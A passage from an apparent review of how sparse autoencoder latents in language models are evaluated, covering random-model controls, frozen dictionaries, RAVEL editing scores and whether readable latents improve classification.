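As a control, the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so its inputs did not identify the tokens. A language model then described each of 100 latents from every SAE and used the descriptions for fuzzing.

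Fuzzing scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained model, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models than in the largest. Reconstruction quality was also similar in many settings.

A possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any one word or concept appears only occasionally, and random weights preserve this. If an activation is a sum of a few directions plus noise, multiplying it by a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

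$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions change from $\mathbf{D}$ to $\mathbf{WD}$, but the list $\mathbf{z}$ of what is active stays the same, so an SAE can find a latent for a particular token even in a random model. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They leave open which explanation matters more.

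Their examples suggest that the random models' latents are mostly of this simple kind. One is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and another on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Heap and colleagues did not run an intrusion test, but latents like these would probably do very well on one, because a judge would only have to find the passage with a different word highlighted.

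To tell such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. They used entropy, $H$, as Morstatter and Liu did for judges' votes, but calculated it from each token's share of the total activation in the latent's strongest examples. $H$ is close to 0 for the "Stark" latent and ln 8, or 2.08, for a latent spread evenly over eight tokens. In the trained model, $H$ increased in later layers, while in the random models it tended to be lower and did not increase in the same way. Only the trained model had many latents with both a high $H$ and a good fuzzing score. This combination is better evidence of something learned than a good score alone, although a latent can have a high $H$ for uninteresting reasons, such as being active on all punctuation.

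Other experiments found a difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues report that, in work by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are sparse in the input, while a useful chess concept such as a fork may not be.

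Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. A latent for "Stark" is also readable, so a high score for it is correct, but the score isn't evidence that the model learned the concept in training.

### How random were the random dictionaries?

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B in four ways:

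- **Ordinary:** training can change everything.
- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that latents add to the reconstruction stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** these directions can change, but their cosine with the starting values has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each latent is active stay random, apart from a threshold.

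For one type of SAE, GPT-4o mini described 200 latents and predicted where they would be active. It averaged 90% accuracy on ordinary latents and 88% on soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing standard benchmarks "may be necessary but is not sufficient" evidence of a meaningful dictionary.

The soft-frozen version is a weak control, however, because a cosine of 0.8 with the random starting direction still allows a lot of learning. A direction can meet that limit and also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Soft-frozen latents can therefore represent learned concepts quite well. Korznikov and colleagues chose this restriction because they had noticed that ordinary training also leaves directions near their starting values.

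The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on several tests. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an accuracy above 70%. The table shows how much variance the SAEs explained and how well people could edit facts with them. The two columns come from different types of SAE.

| Training | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
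| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The benchmarks can detect a dictionary with fully random parts, but they don't show that ordinary training is much better than making small changes to random directions. Even so, fully random directions do surprisingly well.

### Does the input pattern show what a latent does?

The editing score in the table comes from RAVEL, a test in which researchers change latents and check the model's output. For example, they replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

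An intrusion test can't answer this kind of question because it covers only the text that activates a latent. Someone who read the passages for the "short" latent, for example, would say it represents the word "short" and would have no reason to expect that it also gives the model information about the word's first letter. That description is correct for the input but leaves out an important effect on the output.

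A stricter test is to predict each latent's activation strengths from its description, replace the real strengths with the predictions, and see whether the model still works. If the descriptions contain everything that matters, the model's output should hardly change. This is unlikely because the predictions are weak. In the transcoder comparison by Paulo and colleagues, they explained at most about 9% of the variation in the strengths of SAE latents, although the SAEs did fairly well on fuzzing, which only requires recognising a latent's active tokens.

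### Do readable latents help with a task?

Topic models with similar coherence can differ in usefulness. Lund and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which such models differed in how well their topics worked for classifying documents. The more accurate models had topics whose word probabilities differed more from a background distribution.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested latents on 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page or a sentence was grammatical. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, took the activation at the last token, and chose up to 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then compared a logistic regression on these latents with five standard methods that used the original activation.

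One study tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents add anything to standard methods. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, first with SAE methods among the options and then without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE method was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE methods slightly lowered average test performance.

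Readable latents might help more when data are poor, because they could prevent the classifier from learning accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested them with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes and with wrong labels. The latents gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. They often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations when the test texts differed from the training texts.

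One latent had the description "mentions of living rooms". It ranked an English text with the phrase above one without it 99% of the time, but only 64% of the time when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent was not active at all on the French phrase. An intrusion test using only English passages would have given it an excellent score, and the description would have seemed complete.

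Comparisons with weak alternatives can make latents look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues tested an SAE method that used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, instead of its strength on the last token. It beat the standard methods on 19.6% of 60 datasets when those methods used only the last token, but on only 8.7% when they could also use the whole text.

These results are about classification, where Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect set of concepts might offer only a small advantage. A classifier doesn't need readable inputs. For example, one latent identified texts about Italy almost perfectly, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

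A defender of intrusion tests can reply that people need coherence when they want to read the latents, even if it doesn't guarantee anything else. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for punctuation could separate the two groups fairly well, which led them to find that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could not have drawn this conclusion from a latent that made no sense to them. However, they later found the same pattern by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens and reading the highest-scoring ones, so readable latents were convenient but not necessary for finding this problem with the dataset.

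Readable descriptions also make it possible to remove latents that are irrelevant to a task. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance on three datasets where the SAE method had performed poorly on new kinds of text. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the result on two of the datasets, by 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points, but this recovered only a small part of the performance lost when the text changed.
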